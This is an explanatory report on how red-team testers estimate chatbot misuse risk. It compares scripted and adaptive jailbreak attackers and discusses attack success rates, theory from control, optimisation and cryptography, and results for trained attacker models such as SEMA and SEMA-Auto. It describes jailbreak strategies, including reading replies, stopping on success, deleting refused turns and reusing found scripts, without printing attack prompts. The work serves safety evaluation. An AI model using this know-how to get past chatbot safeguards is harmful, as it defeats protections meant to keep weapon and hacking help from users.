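# Open-loop versus adaptive adversaries in estimating chatbot misuse risk

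## What is an open-loop attacker, and what is an adaptive one?

Companies that offer public chatbots try to stop them from helping with serious harm, such as building a weapon or breaking into a computer network. To learn how well that works, testers pose as someone who wants such help and count how often they get it. The count depends on the kind of attacker they play. An open-loop attacker writes every message before the conversation starts and sends them in order, regardless of the replies. An adaptive attacker reads each reply before writing the next message. Estimating misuse risk from these tests requires assuming one kind of attacker or a mixture of both, and that assumption can change the estimate a lot.

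### Safeguards, jailbreaks and the attack success rate

A safeguard is anything meant to stop harmful answers. The UK government's AI Security Institute, in *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, uses the word only for technical measures that keep users from getting harmful information or actions out of a model. In practice, some of these measures work outside the model itself. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical developer that combines several kinds. Refusal training teaches the model to decline harmful requests. A separate classifier screens each request before it reaches the model, and another screens each answer before it reaches the user. The developer bans users who keep sending suspicious requests and uses identity checks to make it hard for them to open new accounts. It also pays people to report vulnerabilities,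 and updates the model and the classifiers every day to fix them. The International AI Safety Report's *Second Key Update* (2025) uses the term "defence-in-depth" for layering safeguards like this so that the failure of one does limited damage.

A jailbreak gets a harmful answer out of the chatbot despite its safeguards. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026), an industry test, defines it as a prompt crafted to bypass those safeguards. The word also covers whole conversations, because an attacker can get a harmful answer over several messages.

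To measure how easily jailbreaks succeed, a tester needs a list of harmful requests, an attacker, a target and a judge. AdvBench, with 520 requests, and HarmBench, with 159 in its standard section, are two public lists that recur in this literature. The attacker turns each request into a message or a series of messages. The target is the chatbot, including any filters around the model. Some testers attack the bare model, which Maple and colleagues expect to be easier to jailbreak. The judge, a person or more often another language model, decides whether the target's answer counts as a success. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of requests for which the attack succeeds. Forty successes on HarmBench's 159 requests give an ASR of about 25%.

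The name "attack success rate" (ASR) is slightly misleading because, as Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues point out in *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026), the rate counts goals met rather than attacks that worked. A tester who makes ten attempts at each request and needs only one to succeed will usually report a higher rate than a tester who makes one attempt. Testers write ASR@N for the share of requests for which at least one of N independent attempts succeeds. They also differ over which reply the judge should read. In *SoK*, a survey of multi-turn jailbreaks, Li, Wulianghai and colleagues (2026) count a success at the first turn whose score reaches a set threshold. Others score only the final reply, so an answer that the target gives early and later withdraws does not count.

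### The two attackers, in words and in symbols

The term "open-loop" comes from control engineering. A boiler on a timer runs for an hour each morning, however warm the house already is. This is open-loop control, because the controller gets no measurement of the result. A thermostat closes the loop by switching the boiler on and off according to the room's temperature. The timer is cheaper and works well enough on an ordinary day, but it can't compensate if someone leaves a window open.

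Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SEMA*, a method for training a language model to write attack scripts, use the term for attacks planned without sight of the target's replies. Several of the same researchers later set the two attackers side by side, under the names "static" and "interactive": Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SEMA-Auto*, write the open-loop attacker as

$$\{q_t^{\text{adv}}\}_{t=1}^{T} \sim \pi_{\mathcal{A}}(\cdot \mid q)$$

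and the adaptive attacker, in its simplest form and with the earlier turns written out, as

$$q_t^{\text{adv}} \sim \pi_{\mathcal{A}}\bigl(\cdot \mid q,\ q_1^{\text{adv}}, r_1,\ \ldots,\ q_{t-1}^{\text{adv}}, r_{t-1}\bigr).$$

Here *q* is the harmful request, *q*ₜ with the superscript "adv" is the attacker's message at turn *t*, *r* stands for the target's replies, and *T* is the number of turns. π with the subscript 𝒜 is the attacker, treated as a probability distribution because an attacker that is itself a language model may write something different each time. The terms to the right of the bar are the information the attacker has. In the first line, it has only the request and draws the whole sequence of messages at once. In the second line, it draws one message at a time, based on the request, its own earlier messages and the replies so far.

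Whether the attacker is open-loop or adaptive, the target produces each reply from the full conversation, including its own earlier replies. A script can therefore build on itself, since the first two messages shape the conversation in which the third arrives. But its author cannot change the third message if the second goes badly.

Many adaptive attackers also have an in-loop judge, which scores each reply during the attack and signals when to change course or stop. Its scores then appear with the replies to the right of the bar. This judge has a separate role from the one that computes the final ASR, although some testers use the same model for both. Li and colleagues stress that it is also separate from the monitoring a company runs on its own chatbot. An adaptive attacker doesn't need an in-loop judge. It may continue until its turns run out or, like the attacker in SEMA-Auto, determine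 for itself when it has reached its goal.

### A quiz bot, twice

Suppose a quiz bot is given the day's answer, Lake Baikal, and told to give hints but never the name. The attacker wins if the bot states the name.

The open-loop attacker writes three messages the night before. The first asks which continent the lake is on. The second thanks the bot for naming the continent and asks what the lake is famous for. The third asks which lake holds that record. In the morning, the attacker sends the first message, and the bot declines to name the continent but offers to talk about depth. The attacker sends the second message anyway, thanking the bot for an answer it never gave. The bot corrects the mistake and repeats its offer. The attacker then sends the third message, which refers to a record that nobody has mentioned. The bot asks which record, but the attacker has no messages left to send.

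The adaptive attacker opens with the same question and gets the same reply. After reading it, the attacker drops the continent and asks how deep the lake is. The bot says that no lake is deeper. In the third message, the attacker asks an ordinary geography question, which lake is the deepest in the world, and the bot answers.

In another run, the bot might name the continent in its first reply and describe the lake as the world's deepest in its second. The script would then do as well as the adaptive attacker. But if the bot reveals the lake's name in its second reply, the adaptive attacker stops, while the script sends its third message anyway. If the bot then declines to say more, a judge who reads only the final reply will record the attack as a failure.

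### Three meanings of "adaptive"

The length of a conversation, the attacker's reaction to replies, and the design of an attack against a particular defence can vary separately, though writers on jailbreaks often conflate them.

An open-loop attacker can send many messages in one conversation. In the SEMA-Auto comparison, the attacker trained with SEMA sends seven messages in every conversation and is open-loop throughout; an attack with a single message is the case *T* = 1. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), a test of commercial chatbots by the research organisation FAR.AI, also counts messages sent after the first reply as static if their wording was fixed in advance. An attacker can adapt without a long conversation by sending one message, reading the refusal, and trying a different wording in a fresh conversation. It can do this many times without any conversation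 reaching a second turn.

In the equations, the two attackers differ in whether they react to the chatbot's replies. This distinction has several names. Timm and colleagues contrast static with dynamic methods. *MT-JailBench* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a framework that breaks attacks into interchangeable components, contrasts offline prompts, planned before the conversation, with online prompts, written during it.

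The remaining sense comes from adversarial machine learning, where an "adaptive" attack is one designed against a known defence. *Defence-aware* is a less confusing term. *Beyond AUROC* (2026), an evaluation of jailbreak detectors, uses "non-adaptive" for an attacker who submits published jailbreaks without tuning them to the detector. *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026), an audit of filters that screen a chatbot's input, also calls its attacker non-adaptive with respect to the defence, though it covers multi-turn conversations. In this sense, an attacker who improvises every message but knows nothing of the filter is non-adaptive, while one who spends a month shaping a message to pass that filter, then sends it unchanged, is adaptive. The labels would be reversed if they described how the attacker uses the chatbot's replies during the conversation.

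### The mixed cases

Few attacks match either equation exactly. For most, it helps to ask whether any reply changed the attacker's later messages. The other differences between attacks are largely differences in budget, meaning the number of turns, retries, restarts and calls to the target that the attacker may use.

A script that stops on success is a hybrid. The attacker wrote all its messages in advance, but someone or something must read the replies to know when to stop. By SEMA-Auto's strict definition, a static attack runs for its planned number of turns. The hybrid is still much closer to the open-loop end, since the replies never change the messages and supply only one yes or no per turn. Stopping on success still helps if the judge scores only the final reply, because it prevents the overshoot in the quiz example. A tester can give every script the same benefit by judging all the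 turns, and Feng and colleagues report an extra version of the ASR in SEMA-Auto that does this for the first ten turns.

A script repeated until it works is open-loop with a larger budget. Chatbots choose their words partly at random, so the same messages can fail on Monday and succeed on Tuesday. If each run succeeds with probability *p*, and the runs are independent, then the chance of at least one success in *K* runs is

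$$1 - (1 - p)^K.$$

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which each try has a 1% chance of success (*p*). Over 392 tries, the chance of at least one success is 98%, even though the attack itself doesn't improve. ASR@N is the right way to report such a result, with N stated.

An attacker that retries after refusals is adaptive, sometimes only barely. One that rewrites the refused message is plainly adaptive, while one that resends it word for word is barely so, because the replies affect only whether it moves on to the next scripted message. Many attacks that begin with a plan are also adaptive. Zhang and colleagues classify three of the five attacks they study as offline, but all three change course in response to what the target does, so an attack they call "offline" is not necessarily open-loop. SEMA-Auto's scheme classifies plans of this kind as interactive attacks because the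 attacker settles the wording of each message only after reading the previous reply. ActorAttack, one of the attacks in its comparison, is adaptive when its revision step is switched on and otherwise follows a script.

Some attackers also delete refused turns, so the target continues from a conversation that contains no refusal. Feng and colleagues treat this as a separate property from reading the replies, though only adaptive attacks do it among those they evaluate. Deletion can distort reported turn counts. One of these attacks appears to need just 2.7 turns on average because that figure omits the turns it deleted.

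The hardest case to classify is a script that someone else found adaptively. A person who copies a jailbreak from a forum and pastes it in is an open-loop attacker, however much trial and error went into finding it. SEMA's scripts have a similar history. The model that writes them was trained by running its scripts against a practice chatbot and rewarding it based on the final reply. Chouldechova and colleagues call an attack a transfer attack if it was developed on a different system from the target, and a direct attack if it was developed on the target itself. Timm and colleagues class a method as dynamic if its search for an attack queries the target repeatedly and adjusts to the outcome, even if the product is a single fixed message. They class a rewrite by a language model as static if the model never sees the target's response.

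These descriptions are compatible, since one concerns the conversation and the other the preparation for it. But a tester needs to report both, because tuning a script on the target takes calls that don't appear in the final conversation, and a company monitoring its accounts might have noticed them.

### One chatbot, several scores

Two public tests from 2026 are open-loop by design. Maple and colleagues sent single fixed messages to eight chatbots whose model weights anyone can download, and the rate of unsafe replies rose from 11.08% for plain requests to 18.65% for jailbreaks. In July, Timm and colleagues searched for universal jailbreaks, defined as those that succeed on more than 75% of the requests in at least one area, such as chemical weapons or hacking. They tried random combinations of static techniques and found one against Grok 4.5 for about $58, but none against Claude Fable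 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. Fixed messages can evidently break some commercial chatbots, but the test doesn't show what an attacker who read the replies would have achieved against the other two.

In SEMA-Auto's tests, GPT-6 Astra's scores on the same 520 requests ranged from 0.4% to 61.0% depending on the attacker. Both open-loop and adaptive attackers appeared near each end of the range, and the highest scores came from attackers trained against that model. In *EvalSafetyGap*, a survey of how researchers evaluate language models, Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) conclude that a low success rate on one set of prompts does not prove that a chatbot is robust, and that a high rate under an adaptive attacker need not describe the risk from ordinary users. They want researchers to report for every test whether the attacker used fixed prompts or adaptive search, how many attempts it had, when it stopped, what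 counted as harmful, who judged, how much the safeguards hindered harmless users, and which version of the system was attacked. If any of these is missing, two success rates that look comparable may measure different things.

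## When can reading the replies help an attacker?

Every script is also an adaptive attack, one that ignores the replies. So if both attackers face the same target and the same judge with the same budget, the best adaptive attacker can't do worse than the best script. *Maximizing Stochastic Monotone Submodular Functions* (2009), a paper on choosing among items of uncertain value, makes the same observation about optimisation in general. If *V*(π) is the probability that attacker π succeeds, then

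$$\max_{\pi\ \text{adaptive}} V(\pi)\ \ \ge\ \max_{\pi\ \text{scripted}} V(\pi),$$

because the set of attackers on the left contains every attacker on the right.

The inequality concerns the best attacker of each kind, but testers only ever compare one particular adaptive attacker with one particular script, and the script may win. Against DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Feng and colleagues measured 54.8% for the best script and 43.8% for the best of the earlier adaptive attacks. This doesn't contradict the inequality, because the winning script also counts as an adaptive attacker, one that ignores the replies.

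Adaptive attackers can lose to open-loop ones because using a reply well takes skill. The language model that Feng and colleagues started from tended to stop after a refusal and carry on after the target complied. Ordinary reinforcement learning made this worse, and within one or two updates the model either always stopped or always continued, whatever the target replied. An in-loop judge can also mislead an attacker if its standard for success differs from the final judge's.

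### When the replies are no news

Suppose the target is deterministic, so that the same conversation always produces the same reply, and the attacker has an exact copy of it. The attacker can then run the best adaptive attack against the copy and save the messages as a script. The real target will give the same replies to that script, so the outcome will be the same. The best script therefore does as well as the best adaptive attacker.

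Replies give an attacker no new information if the attacker knows exactly how the target works and the target always answers the same input the same way. Both conditions are necessary. If the target picks its words at random, even someone with a perfect copy can't predict which reply will come. If the attacker doesn't know how the target behaves, even replies that never vary are informative, because they help show which of several fixed behaviours it has. Someone who downloads an open-weight model and switches off random sampling comes close to meeting both conditions, while someone using a commercial chatbot usually meets neither.

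Even when the attacker can't predict a reply, reading it helps them choose what to send next only if it changes which message is best. If the same message is best whatever the reply, the attacker can use the reply only to decide when to stop.

### Ten hidden states

Suppose a target is in one of ten equally likely hidden states. In each state, it complies with exactly one framing of the harmful request and refuses the other nine. Its reply to one harmless question reveals the state. The attack succeeds if the target complies on any turn.

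The adaptive attacker asks the harmless question, reads the answer and sends the matching framing, so it always succeeds in two turns. Asking the question doesn't help a two-turn script, because its second message is already written. The script does best by sending two different framings, which succeeds with probability 0.2. Each further framing adds 0.1, so a ten-turn script also always succeeds. In this version of the example, feedback reduces the number of turns the attacker needs, but an attacker with ten turns can succeed without it.

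If one rule changes so that a wrong framing ends the conversation, the script succeeds with probability 0.1, however long it is. Its first framing is right with probability 0.1, and if that framing is wrong, the target never receives the rest. The adaptive attacker still succeeds every time, because the harmless question isn't a framing and so doesn't end the conversation.

| Attacker | Success if a wrong framing costs one turn | Success if a wrong framing ends the conversation |
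|---|---|---|
| Adaptive, asks the question, 2 turns | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Adaptive, never asks it, 2 turns | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Script, 2 turns | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Script, 10 turns | 1.0 | 0.1 |

The attacker in the second row reads every reply but gains nothing. A refusal rules out one state and leaves nine, all equally likely, so its next framing is no better than the script's. The attacker in the first row has an advantage because it can ask a question whose reply helps it choose what to try next. Control theorists call this kind of move "probing". In *Caution, Probing, and the Value of Information*, Bar-Shalom and Tse (1976) derived separate terms for the part of a control policy that experiments on an unknown system and the part that acts cautiously because the system is unknown.

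Extra tries can replace feedback unless failures carry a heavy penalty. A script can recover from a refusal that only uses up a turn, but not from one that closes the conversation or counts towards a ban. It also matters whether the attacker can start new conversations. If the target keeps the same state across them, ten one-message conversations work as well as one ten-message script. If it draws a new state each time, the chance of success grows more slowly, as with any independent repeats.

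### How much one reply can tell

To identify one of ten equally likely states, the attacker needs log₂ 10, or about 3.3, bits of information. The answer to the harmless question provides all of them at once, while the reply to a first framing, which may be a refusal, provides 0.47 bits on average.

Kaneko and Baldwin (2025), in *Bits Leaked per Query*, build a theory of attack costs on this quantity. They write *I* for the information that one reply carries about whatever the attacker is trying to find out, and ε for the failure probability the attacker will tolerate. The number of queries then scales as

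$$N \approx \frac{\log_2(1/\varepsilon)}{I}.$$

For a 1% failure probability, the formula gives about 13 queries if each reply provides half a bit of information, and about 660 if each provides a hundredth of a bit. Kaneko and Baldwin overstate the result by presenting it as a strict minimum for every adaptive attacker. In the ten-state example, one question gives the answer with no chance of error, while the formula gives a minimum of three queries for a failure probability of one in a thousand. The formula is better suited to noisy replies, where each answer shifts the odds a little and the attacker has to accumulate evidence.

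In Kaneko and Baldwin's experiments on seven language models, some attackers revised their queries after each response, and the number of queries they needed fell in almost exact inverse proportion to the information per reply, as predicted. The experiments varied this information by adding the model's visible reasoning or the probabilities it assigned to its words. On a logarithmic plot, the predicted slope is −1, and the average slopes for the seven models lay between −1.03 and −0.97. For attackers that sent paraphrases without using the responses, the slopes ranged from −0.32 to 0.26, so richer replies gave them little consistent benefit, as expected. But the adaptive attackers also used different search methods, so the experiment can't isolate how much reading the replies helped.

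### Is there a typical size for the advantage?

Optimisation researchers call the ratio between the two optima the "adaptivity gap". It is the expected value of the best adaptive policy divided by that of the best non-adaptive one, in the worst case for a given type of problem. Barak and Talgam-Cohen (2026), in *Stochastic Knapsack*, trace the concept to a packing problem in which each item has a known value and a random size, which the packer learns only by putting the item in. In the ordinary version, a packer who overflows the knapsack loses only the value of the last item, but in the risky version they lose everything packed so far, much as a wrong framing can end a conversation.

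The gap lies between 1.37 and 4 in the ordinary version and between 2 and 8.47 in the risky one. These ranges fit the idea that feedback is more valuable in this problem when failures are more damaging, but they overlap, so they don't prove it. Barak and Talgam-Cohen also find that a packer who may check the knapsack once in the risky version can do up to 1.69 times as well as one who never checks. An attacker who reads one reply and scripts the rest is in a similar position, and may get much of the benefit of reading replies with little effort.

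The gap is very different in other problems. In *Maximizing Stochastic Monotone Submodular Functions*, it is e/(e − 1), or about 1.58. *Adaptive Submodularity* (2010) contains a covering problem in which the gap grows almost in proportion to the number of items, and *Secretary, Prophet, and Stochastic Probing via Big-Decisions-First* (2026) constructs a search problem in which it grows without limit. The gap also grows without limit if the ten-state example is extended to *n* states and a wrong framing ends the conversation, because the adaptive attacker then does *n* times as well as any script.

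A tester can't multiply a script's success rate by a standard factor to get an adaptive attacker's rate. The optimisation results also assume that whoever designs the policy knows all the probabilities. But someone trying to jailbreak a commercial chatbot has to guess what states it might be in, and may never think of the question that would reveal its state.

### Oblivious and adaptive adversaries

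The same distinction has a long history in the theory of online algorithms, which must answer each request before the next arrives. A standard example is a cache with room for *K* pages. When a user requests a page that isn't there, the algorithm fetches it and throws another page out. To judge such an algorithm, theorists imagine an adversary who chooses the requests. They compare the number of fetches the algorithm makes with the fewest possible for the same requests, and call the worst ratio the competitive ratio.

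Ben-David, Borodin and colleagues (1994), in *On the Power of Randomization in Online Algorithms*, distinguish oblivious adversaries, which write the whole sequence of requests in advance, from adaptive ones, which choose each request after seeing the algorithm's earlier answers. Both kinds know how the algorithm works, so the difference, as Albers puts it in *Online algorithms*, is whether the adversary sees the outcomes of the algorithm's earlier random choices.

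Seeing the algorithm's responses can help an adversary a great deal in caching. The worst request is always for the page that the algorithm has just evicted. An adaptive adversary can see which page that was. An oblivious adversary can work it out in advance if the algorithm is deterministic, but has to guess if it is randomised. For a cache of *K* pages, no deterministic algorithm can achieve a competitive ratio below *K*, whereas a randomised one facing an oblivious adversary can achieve roughly the logarithm of *K*. With 100 pages, the ratios are 100 and about 5.2.

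There is no difference between the adversaries when the algorithm is deterministic, because its answers are "completely predictable", as Ben-David and colleagues put it. This is the same argument as the one about the exact copy.

Their main results show that how much randomness helps against an adaptive adversary depends on how the adversary serves its own requests, because the algorithm's performance is compared with the adversary's. The strongest adversary waits until the end and then serves the whole sequence optimally. Randomness doesn't help against this adversary, because a deterministic algorithm can achieve any ratio that a randomised one can. The proof treats the problem as a two-player game. If the adversary has a strategy that beats every deterministic algorithm, that strategy also beats any random mixture of them. If it has no such strategy, a safe answer exists at every point,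 and an algorithm that always picks a safe answer doesn't need randomness.

A weaker adaptive adversary must serve each request as soon as it makes the request. Randomness can give limited help against this adversary. If one randomised algorithm achieves a ratio of *c* against it, and another achieves *d* against the oblivious adversary, then some deterministic algorithm achieves a ratio no worse than *c* × *d*.

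Random wording may protect a chatbot more from scripts than from people who read its replies, but the oblivious adversary in the theory differs from a real attacker in two ways. First, the oblivious adversary has a complete description of the algorithm, which few people attacking a commercial chatbot have. Reading the replies can therefore help an attacker even if the chatbot is fully deterministic, as it does with the ten-state target once its state is set. Second, the oblivious adversary wants to raise the algorithm's average cost, while an attacker needs only one harmful answer and can send the same script again. Random wording makes the chatbot harder to plan for, but it also means that a script that failed once may work when it is sent again.

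### Attackers in cryptography

Cryptographers classify attackers by when they can make queries. In a chosen-ciphertext attack, the attacker can submit encrypted messages and receive the decrypted text. The goal is to learn something about one particular ciphertext, called the challenge. Bellare, Desai and colleagues (1998), in *Relations Among Notions of Security for Public-Key Encryption Schemes*, compare two versions of this attack. In the non-adaptive version, the attacker can request decryptions only before seeing the challenge. In the adaptive version, the attacker can also request them afterward, for anything except the challenge itself. The paper shows that if any scheme is secure against non-adaptive attacks, then there is a scheme that is secure against those attacks but not against adaptive ones.

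Their non-adaptive attacker can base each query on the answers to earlier ones, though not on the challenge, so it isn't sending a fixed script. The non-adaptive attacker in Pietrzak's *Composition Does Not Imply Adaptive Security* is closer to that, because it has to fix every query before seeing any answer. Under a standard assumption, Pietrzak constructs two functions whose outputs look random to any such attacker, then shows that when the outputs are combined, an adaptive attacker can recover both secret keys with three queries. Each function releases its key if a query passes a hidden check, which a query will almost certainly fail unless the attacker built it from earlier answers.

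A chatbot could conceivably have two safeguards that each pass every scripted test but fail together against someone who reads the replies. However, Pietrzak designed his functions to fail in this way, so his result shows only that such failures are possible and doesn't indicate how common they are.

Attackers can also use feedback to break real protocols. Bleichenbacher's attack, in *Chosen Ciphertext Attacks Against Protocols Based on the RSA Encryption Standard PKCS*, needed only one bit from each reply, showing whether a submitted ciphertext had the right format. It took roughly a million queries. Manger later attacked a newer version of the standard with little more than log₂ *n* queries, where *n* is a large number in the public key. A 1,024-bit key would require a little over a thousand queries.

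Cryptographers have also studied the costly-failure rule. *Non-Malleable Encryption*, by Coretti, Dodis and colleagues, defines a "self-destruct" attack, in which the decryption service stops permanently after the first invalid ciphertext. The attacker can adapt freely until it makes a mistake, like the attacker in the ten-state example who asks harmless questions first. The paper shows how to build encryption that resists this attack from the most basic kind of secure encryption. When it was written, nobody knew whether the same could be done for the full adaptive attack. A chatbot user, however, can usually open a new conversation after the old one ends.

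Cryptography also sets a stricter standard of success. A cipher that failed once in 250 attempts would count as broken, while for a chatbot that might be a good score. Cryptographers want protection from any feasible attacker, however unlikely. Bellare and colleagues warn against taking their attack scenarios too literally, because the definitions are meant to make encryption schemes safe as components of larger systems. An estimate of misuse, however, has to treat its attacker as a description of real people, since it depends on how many of them would behave that way.

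### Adaptive search, scripted use

The inequality at the start of this section counts only the messages in the final conversation. An attacker can read all the replies it needs before then, on its own account or its own copy of the model, and pass on only the messages that worked to people who can paste them in without knowing why they work.

How much an attacker can reuse from a search depends on what stays the same between the search and the later use. Suppose the hidden state in the ten-state example is fixed for the released version of the chatbot and is the same for every user. Once one person has asked the revealing question, a one-message script works for everybody, even if a wrong framing would end the conversation. If the state is drawn separately for each conversation, the search result doesn't help in other conversations, and the script works one time in ten. An update that redraws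 the state also returns the script's chance of success to 0.1 until someone searches again.

Real chatbots seem to fall between these cases. SEMA trains an attacker on a practice chatbot, and the attacker then writes fixed scripts. The method needs no new search for each target, which Feng and colleagues count as a practical advantage. An attacker that had practised only on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open-weight model, wrote seven-message scripts that reached 54.8% on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, so some of what it learned evidently applied to both models. But Feng and colleagues thought attackers with only that practice could not succeed against GPT-5.4, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-6 Astra, and trained new ones directly against each.

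Searching for a working script first also means that the searcher takes the refusals and perhaps a ban. The people who use the finished script may succeed with their first message, so penalties for wrong guesses hardly affect them.

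## How do the two attackers compare when tested side by side?

The cleanest test would run one attacker twice against the same target, with the same number of turns and the same judge, but hide the target's replies from the attacker in one run. The closest experiments all change something else too, usually the model that writes the messages or its training.

### From human testers to trained scripts

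Early evidence in favour of adaptive attackers came from a 2024 study of human testers, *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, by Li, Han and colleagues at the data company Scale AI. The testers held conversations with models protected by published defences and succeeded on more than 70% of HarmBench requests. The developers of those defences had reported success rates below 10% for automated attacks that send a single message. The testers could read every reply, but they also had human judgement and could send several messages. Without a fixed script of several messages for comparison, it is unclear how much of the difference came from reading the replies.

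SEMA, published in February 2026, provided a strong script of this kind. Feng and colleagues left out the target's replies because an attacker that reacts to them has many more possible conversations to search during training, and because the replies can lead it off course, a problem they call "intent drift". For example, if the target answers a question about hacking with remarks about ethics, the attacker's next message may be about ethics too. On the open-weight model GPT-oss-20B, ActorAttack avoided a refusal on 88.3% of AdvBench requests, but a strict judge counted only 6.5% of the answers as harmful.

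SEMA's training had two stages. The attacker model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, first learned from its own output to write scripts in a usable format. In the second stage, it wrote several scripts for each training request, and the researchers ran them against a practice target. Another model scored the target's last reply to each script on whether it still addressed the original request, how harmful it was and how much detail it gave. Reinforcement learning then made the attacker more likely to write scripts like the high-scoring ones.

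The trained scripts succeeded on 80.1% of AdvBench requests, averaged over three targets. The best adaptive attack tested, Crescendo, which escalates gradually in response to the replies, averaged 39.9%. But the comparison was unfair to the adaptive attacks, because Feng and colleagues had run nearly all of them against one model, GPT-4.1-mini, and reused the resulting messages on the other targets. The reused messages were fixed scripts that did not adapt to the other targets' replies.

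In SEMA-Auto, Feng and colleagues ran the same attacks live against each target, which allows a rough comparison with their February paper. In that paper, four of the attacks (Crescendo, GOAT, CoA and FITD) received replies only from GPT-4.1-mini. When they received replies from the actual target instead, their average success rate on HarmBench rose by 12.7 percentage points against Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and by 11.2 against Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. Against GPT-4.1-mini, which supplied the replies both times, the average rose by only 2.2 points. On AdvBench, it rose by 5.3 points against Llama and 1.9 against Qwen, and fell by 4.3 against GPT-4.1-mini. After subtracting the change against GPT-4.1-mini, receiving the actual target's replies seems to have added between 6 and 11 points. This estimate is loose because the researchers also changed some of the attacks' settings between the two papers,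 and the results for single attacks changed by much more than the average.

### SEMA against SEMA-Auto

SEMA-Auto, published in October 2026, is the adaptive counterpart to SEMA. Its attacker reads each reply, decides whether it has reached its goal and, if not, writes the next message. Training again had two stages. In the first, the base model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, wrote complete scripts, and the researchers ran them against the practice target and marked where each conversation should have stopped. Only 13% of the scripts succeeded at any point. The model learned the format and the stopping rule from these examples, and after this stage it succeeded on 32.2% of AdvBench requests, averaged over four targets. The second stage, reinforcement learning with separate supervision of the decision to stop, raised this to 84.2%.

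Both attackers practised on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using 416 of the 520 AdvBench requests and none from HarmBench. Feng and colleagues then tested each attacker on that model and four others, allowing one attempt per request and judging only the final reply. The main results use a judge built on GPT-4o-mini for AdvBench and HarmBench's own classifier for HarmBench. The table gives the success rates in percent.

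| Target | AdvBench, script | AdvBench, adaptive | HarmBench, script | HarmBench, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct (practice target) | 79.0 | 77.5 | 73.0 | 77.4 |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 79.6 | 87.1 | 77.4 | 95.6 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 81.3 | 89.2 | 80.5 | 90.6 |
| GPT-4o | 77.9 | 83.1 | 62.9 | 80.5 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 54.8 | 76.0 | 43.4 | 66.7 |
| Average | 74.5 | 82.6 | 67.4 | 82.2 |

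On AdvBench, the adaptive attacker averaged 82.6% and the script 74.5%. The script led by 1.5 points on Llama, which both had trained on, but that lead means little because the script's own score on Llama changed by 1.8 points between the February and October papers. The adaptive attacker's largest lead, 21.2 points, was on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which neither had trained on, and it accounts for more than half of the difference between the averages. This fits the theory that the target's replies help an attacker most when the target is unfamiliar. The script had already learned what works on Llama during training, so replies could add little there.

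However, reading the replies didn't consistently help against three unfamiliar targets with stronger safety training. With no further practice, the adaptive attacker succeeded on 11.9% of AdvBench requests against GPT-oss-120B, compared with 8.5% for the script. Its success rate was lower than the script's against GPT-5.4 (4.6% versus 9.0%) and Claude Haiku 4.5 (1.7% versus 2.1%). Perhaps these models refused so consistently that their replies gave the attacker little useful information.

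Feng and colleagues then trained new versions of both attackers directly against each of these models and GPT-6 Astra. This required a lot of access to the models. The reinforcement learning stage for one adaptive attacker involved about 34,000 practice conversations, by their stated settings. Across the four models, the adaptive attacker averaged 67.0% on AdvBench, compared with 61.0% for the script. On HarmBench, the adaptive attacker averaged 59.6% and the script 45.8%.

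The results against GPT-6 Astra depend heavily on the list and the judge. On AdvBench, the adaptive attacker reached 61.0% and the script 59.8%, a difference of about six requests out of 520, but the script was slightly ahead under HarmBench's classifier. On HarmBench, the adaptive attacker led by 38.4% to 26.4% under that classifier, but only by 18.9% to 17.6% under the stricter GPT-4o-mini judge. The judge also affects the comparison on the original five targets, where the adaptive attacker's average lead was about 3 points on each list under Qwen3Guard, the most lenient of the three judges.

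### A trained script against other adaptive attackers

The script also beat most of the adaptive attackers in the comparison. Five of these are general-purpose language models with no special training that follow written instructions and read the target's replies. Under the main judges, the script did better than all five on each of the five original targets and on both lists, even though some of them ran on much larger models, such as GPT-4o. Against GPT-6 Astra, none of the five exceeded 6.3% on either list, while the script trained for that model reached 59.8% and 26.4%. The script did not always come out ahead under other judges. With Qwen3Guard as the judge, for example, Crescendo scored 66.0% on HarmBench against DeepSeek-V4-Flash, while the script scored 53.5%.

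Training doesn't guarantee that an adaptive attacker will beat a script either. *Not All Turns Matter* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) introduced TRACE, an adaptive attacker that also learns by reinforcement. In the SEMA-Auto tests, TRACE used the same base model and practice target as SEMA-Auto but averaged only 53.5% on AdvBench. On HarmBench it roughly matched the script, at 67.9% to 67.4%, but the final judge there was the same classifier TRACE uses to decide when to stop. Under the GPT-4o-mini judge, the script scored 43.9% and TRACE 37.0%. Even after training against GPT-6 Astra, TRACE reached just 4.2% on AdvBench.

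A low score for an adaptive attacker may therefore reflect the attacker's weakness more than the target's robustness. A tester who had run only TRACE or the five untrained attackers against GPT-6 Astra would have judged it far more robust than it was against the trained script.

### Judging the last reply or every reply

SEMA's scripts always run for seven messages, so they can continue past a success, as the script in the quiz example did. Feng and colleagues judged every reply in every conversation. Of the scripted conversations that contained a success, 10.9% to 30.8% ended on a reply that the same judge did not count as a success, depending on the list and the judge. For SEMA-Auto, the range was 3.7% to 13.4%.

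The next table gives the average success rates in percent on the five original targets under three scoring rules.

| List and replies judged | Script | Adaptive | Adaptive lead in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench, final reply | 74.5 | 82.6 | 8 |
| AdvBench, any of the first ten | 88.6 | 87.0 | −2 |
| AdvBench, any of the first three | 82.2 | 85.1 | 3 |
| HarmBench, final reply | 67.4 | 82.2 | 15 |
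| HarmBench, any of the first ten | 83.8 | 88.8 | 5 |
| HarmBench, any of the first three | 75.3 | 86.2 | 11 |

Counting a harmful answer in any reply removes about two-thirds of the adaptive attacker's lead on HarmBench and puts the script slightly ahead on AdvBench. The change is even larger for DeepSeek-V4-Flash on HarmBench, where the lead falls from 23 points to 7. Much of the adaptive attacker's lead therefore came from stopping once it had a harmful answer, rather than from getting harmful answers more often.

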